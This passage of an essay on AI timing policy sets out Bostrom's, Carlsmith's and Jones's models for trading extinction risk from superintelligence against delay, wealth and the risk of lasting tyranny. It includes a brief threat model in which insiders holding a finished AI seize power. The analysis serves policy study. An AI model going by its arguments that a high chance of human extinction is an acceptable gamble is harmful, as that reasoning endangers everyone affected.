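2. It would not be bad if everyone alive died painlessly and an equally good civilisation took their place.
3. Humanity's descendants would build an equally valuable civilisation even after a delay of a million years.
4. Good things matter just as much however late they come.

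Giving up the first assumption matters less than it seems to. If each extra galaxy adds less value than the last, delay does less harm, because people lose only the least valuable part of the future. But the future as a whole would also be less valuable, so the interests of people now alive would no longer seem negligible in comparison.

The fourth assumption matters much more. If good things lose 1 per cent of their value for every year people wait for them, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a delay of about one year instead of ten million. But it is hard to see why a person's suffering should matter less just because she lives later. Tyler Cowen, who favours fast AI development, thinks it shouldn't.

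Barnett's objection to the third assumption is strong for a delay of a million years, since human values would surely change in that time. It is weaker for a delay of ten years, unless the delay itself changes people. If a police state taught several generations to fear new ideas, the civilisation that eventually settled the galaxies might be worth less. Losing even 1 per cent of its value would matter as much as a ten-million-year delay. So someone who counts the whole future can ignore a short spell of bad government only if it has no lasting effect on what people value.

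The second assumption is that people now alive are replaceable. Bostrom had already considered dropping it. If people alive today have even a small chance of living to enjoy an enormously better future, they have a strong interest in reaching it before they die. Someone who cared mainly about them would have to balance safety against speed.

### Counting the people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes this calculation for people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have an operation that might kill them immediately. Without the operation, the disease will eventually kill them.

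He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he supposes, people have on average 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that age, fewer than one person in a thousand dies each year, so people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when:

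(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends on the huge gain in lifespan. If people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The limit on acceptable risk hardly depends on freedom. If life after the launch were worth only half as much per year, because people lived under a government they could not remove, the limit would fall from 97 per cent to 94. A person who accepted this calculation would risk almost certain death for a very long life in an unfree society. Bostrom's model allows for differences in the quality of life, but 1,400 years outweigh almost any difference a reader is likely to enter.

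People could also wait and make the launch safer. As a rough rule, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more percentage points than the percentage of people who would die that year. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because people soon have little left to gain by waiting if it improves very fast, and gain little from the start if it hardly improves at all.

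Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they live twice as long or die immediately, and when Bostrom allows for this caution, the best delays get longer. Caring less about the distant future also lengthens them, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now. But he thinks researchers would learn fastest once they had the finished system to study. He therefore often favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely.

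A short pause at the end would need much less policing than a long worldwide ban. But during those months, whoever held the finished system would have far stronger AI than anyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a few insiders could seize power in this situation. Pausing then may therefore endanger freedom, even if it is a good time to pause for safety.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. He recognises that people may not want what is best for them alone, because they also care about their grandchildren. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who gives his age as 58, calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that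 a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. This is worrying because an ageing ruler could have a personal reason to launch earlier than his people would want.

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a critic expected people to quote it loosely in support of acceleration, even though it leaves out most moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse its viewpoint all things considered, but thought it could be part of a more plausible view. The paper also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, the economy might shrink and people might fight over what was left, or governments might build a strong system of control and move towards totalitarianism. His calculations leave out these possibilities, so the delays he arrives at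 are best only if pausing has no such effects.

### How fast the risk must fall

Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to leave out future people, and also questions one of Bostrom's numbers. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, but about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Carlsmith says he hasn't fully worked out why the two figures differ. One reason is that people mostly die old. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the next few years. The 0.75 per cent figure is better for a short delay, but it would be too low over several decades because the people alive today would get older.

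Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to civilisation, which something other than AI could destroy, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease. He puts that risk at about 10 per cent a century, or 0.1 per cent a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed all these dangers, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

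Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by three-tenths of its current level each year, so that it is 14 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after two. By the rough rule, people should wait three years if the background rate is Bostrom's death rate, six if it is Carlsmith's rate for individuals, and twelve if it is his rate for civilisation. So counting future generations makes the best delay four times as long as it is with Bostrom's figure, but it still doesn't justify waiting for ever.

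Carlsmith also uses this arithmetic against some supporters of a pause. They sometimes talk as though a pause would be worthwhile even if the risk from AI were 1 per cent or less, without asking how fast that risk was falling. If another year of research would reduce the risk by only a twentieth of a percentage point, waiting could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

The least certain part of Carlsmith's argument is how fast safety research lowers the risk, because nobody has measured it. A decade of work might remove most of the danger or hardly any. The other dangers could also grow during a delay, for example if weaker AI helped people make biological weapons, and he says this is his biggest doubt.

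His figures also describe a slowdown with no side effects beyond the delay. Adding *t* makes the test stricter. In the example, the fast path has an *e* of 20 per cent and a *t* of 5 per cent. If a year's delay cuts *e* to 19 per cent and civilisation faces its usual 0.1 per cent risk in the meantime, the delay is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of lasting tyranny. A six-week delay by one company would surely pass this test, but a year in which governments built a permanent system for watching researchers might not.

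### Wealth against survival

Many people want fast AI development because it could make them richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk that wealth would justify. In his simplest example, running advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance each year that everybody dies. A planner decides how many years to run it before switching it off for good.

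Jones starts from the estimate that a year of life in America is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Economists get such figures partly from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. A 1 per cent chance of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent that people gain, so the planner should run the AI at first. As people get richer, though, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

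How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which describes how much wellbeing people get from consumption. Jones uses this one:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>/(1 − *γ*)

Here *c* is consumption, *ū* is a constant that sets the worth of being alive, and *γ* determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of *c*, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With the numbers above, the results are:

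| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 per cent higher | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 per cent higher | 2 per cent |

If AI carried a 1 per cent annual risk of killing everyone, a planner with logarithmic utility would run it long enough to accept a one-in-three chance of that outcome, while a planner with a slightly different view of wealth would stop running the AI within five years. If the annual risk were 2 per cent, none of the three planners considered should run the AI at all.

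When *γ* is above 1, there is a limit to how much good wealth can do. With *γ* at 2, a year of life today is worth 6 units in Jones's model, and a year with infinite consumption is worth only 7. Jones doesn't apply this scale to freedom, but we can. If people minded losing their freedom as much as losing two months of life every year, they would lose one unit, and no finite amount of wealth would make up for it. With *γ* at 1, the benefit of wealth has no limit, so enough wealth could make up for any finite loss of freedom.

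*AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, explains that longer life is the main exception to Jones's caution. Extra years don't lose their value as extra consumption does, and they directly offset the years that people might lose in a catastrophe. A planner who cared only about the length of people's lives would accept a one-off risk of up to 50 per cent to double everyone's life expectancy. Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Jones would accept much more risk for longer lives than for greater wealth.

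In the simple model, the planner can run AI now or give it up, but can't pause in the hope that research will make it safer. Houlden (2024) added this option in an extension of "The AI Dilemma". He later found that a coding mistake had hidden some of the best solutions, and the corrected version showed that pausing was best in some cases where his original table had not. Jones's annual risk of 1 per cent is also an assumption, and the results change completely if it doubles.

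### Whether faster growth could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, deny that growth and survival usually conflict. They distinguish *state risk*, which comes from being at a certain level of technology, from *transition risk*, which comes from the act of discovering new technology. A world with nuclear weapons and no reliable defence faces state risk every year it stays that way, so people face less of this risk if they pass through the dangerous stage quickly. A laboratory creates transition risk when it builds an AI system whose effects nobody can predict.

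For state risk, the mathematics is simple. If *A* is the level of technology and *δ*(*A*) is the yearly danger at that level, the total danger is:

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

Here *t* is time. Dividing by the speed of progress gives each level of technology less weight when people pass through it quickly. The chance of surviving for ever is exp(−*X*), so a smaller *X* means better odds. If a stage with a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent lasts 40 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 18 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if it lasts 20 years. A society that stopped for ever at a level with any constant risk would eventually suffer a catastrophe. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of one within a thousand years would be 63 per cent.

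Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer people are willing to spend more on safety, so danger might rise at first as technology improves and then fall, much as air pollution did in many rich countries. They conclude that if governments regulate well, faster progress would probably lower the total risk or leave it unchanged.

The result depends on good regulation. In one of their own examples, safety policy improves only as time passes, however fast technology moves. Speeding up technology can then turn a future with some chance of lasting survival into one where catastrophe is eventually certain. This is a serious problem for applying the result to AI, because legislatures take years to pass laws and the best models change every few months.

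The argument is also weaker for transition risk, which probably includes much of the danger from superintelligence. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly risk grows with the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, doing ten dangerous experiments in five years is as risky as doing them in ten years. If *ζ* is 2, going twice as fast makes each year four times as dangerous and halves the number of years, so the total danger doubles. Better policy could offset this increase. Carlsmith's view that safety research takes time at each stage is a reason to think *ζ* is above 1 for AI, though nobody knows its value.

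In the model, people give up some consumption for safety. They might give up freedom instead. If people want more safety as they get richer, they may accept more cameras and permits as well as better vaccines. The mechanism that lowers *e* could then raise *t*, and growth would make a society safer and less free.

### Whether freedom can be traded at all

The formula assumes that enough safety can make up for any loss of freedom, which many philosophers would reject. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a reasonably well-off society may restrict basic liberties only for the sake of liberty, not to make people richer. On his view, faster growth could not justify closing newspapers. But a slowdown might still be acceptable, since extinction would end everyone's liberty.

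Someone who thinks that people have rights no government may violate could apply the formula only to policies that respect those rights. She would rule out reading private letters without a warrant, for example, and then choose the remaining policy with the highest *V*. This doesn't automatically favour fast development, because a company that exposes everyone to a serious risk of death without their consent may violate their rights too. Strict rights are hard to defend when respecting them would lead to extinction. Robert Nozick, who gave rights great weight, left open whether people may violate them to prevent a moral catastrophe.

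An average also doesn't show how a loss is distributed. A 5 per cent fall in *q* might mean that everyone has slightly less freedom, or that one person in twenty is in prison and nobody else notices any change. Most people would consider the second society much worse, even though *V* is the same in both.

### Tyranny that is worse than extinction

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, describes a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime keeps control permanently through surveillance and indoctrination. According to Faster, please!, he treats it as similar to extinction because it would end human potential. That corresponds to a *w* of about 0. But most people who lived under dictators in the last century did not wish they were dead, and they still had friends, music and children. If life under a lasting tyranny is worth half as much as life in a free society, the slow path in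 the example is better as long as its *t* is below 27 per cent.

A regime that tortured people on a huge scale could be much worse than extinction, and its victims might be unable to escape even by dying. But very low values of *w* have strange results. If *w* is below −19, the fast path in the example is worse than everyone dying. The slow path also becomes harder to defend, because the limit on its *t* approaches 4.4 per cent as *w* falls. This is below the fast path's 5 per cent because more people survive on the slow path to live under the tyranny.

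One reason not to set *w* so low is that people can be wrong about whether a tyranny is permanent, while extinction certainly is. If a regime that looked permanent had a one-in-five chance of falling early and leaving a free society behind, that chance alone would be worth 0.2. Carlsmith doesn't try to say whether permanent authoritarianism or extinction deserves more attention, but he doubts that people worried about AI safety can ignore permanent authoritarianism.

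### Choosing when the numbers are guesses

Neither *e* nor *t* has an established value. Estimates of *e* run from about 1 per cent to near certainty, and the evidence on *t* is mostly about how governments use AI today, not about regimes that nobody could overthrow. Suppose a slowdown always halves *e*. If *e* starts at 2 per cent, the slow path's *t* must stay below 6 per cent for the slowdown to be worthwhile. If *e* starts at 50 per cent, *t* can be as high as 37 per cent. Asking how high *t* would have to be to change the decision is therefore more useful than calculating one value of *V*.

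Using the average of many guesses can also mislead people, because the two risks may be connected. If AI turns out to be very hard to control, a slowdown might need harsher enforcement, so *t* would be highest where *e* is highest. Or a competent and honest government might lower both.

People can also learn more before they commit. Suppose fast development is equally likely to have an *e* of 2 per cent or 38 per cent, and slow development would halve *e* but have a *t* of 20 per cent. With *w* at 0 and the fast path's *t* still at 5 per cent, the fast path is worth 0.76 on average and the slow path 0.72, so a government that had to decide today should go fast. If it could first find out the fast path's *e*, it would go fast at 2 per cent and slow at 38 per cent. That would raise the average to 0.79, so the information would be worth about 3 per cent of a free future.

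Bostrom reaches a similar result when he adds safety tests to his model. People do better to base the launch date on test results than to fix it in advance, launching soon if a system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. He warns that this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. Testing an AI system also does not show whether the authority that ordered the test will give up its powers. People would have to watch whether officials obey courts and let restrictions expire, and if officials did not, it might be too late to remove them by the time people found out.
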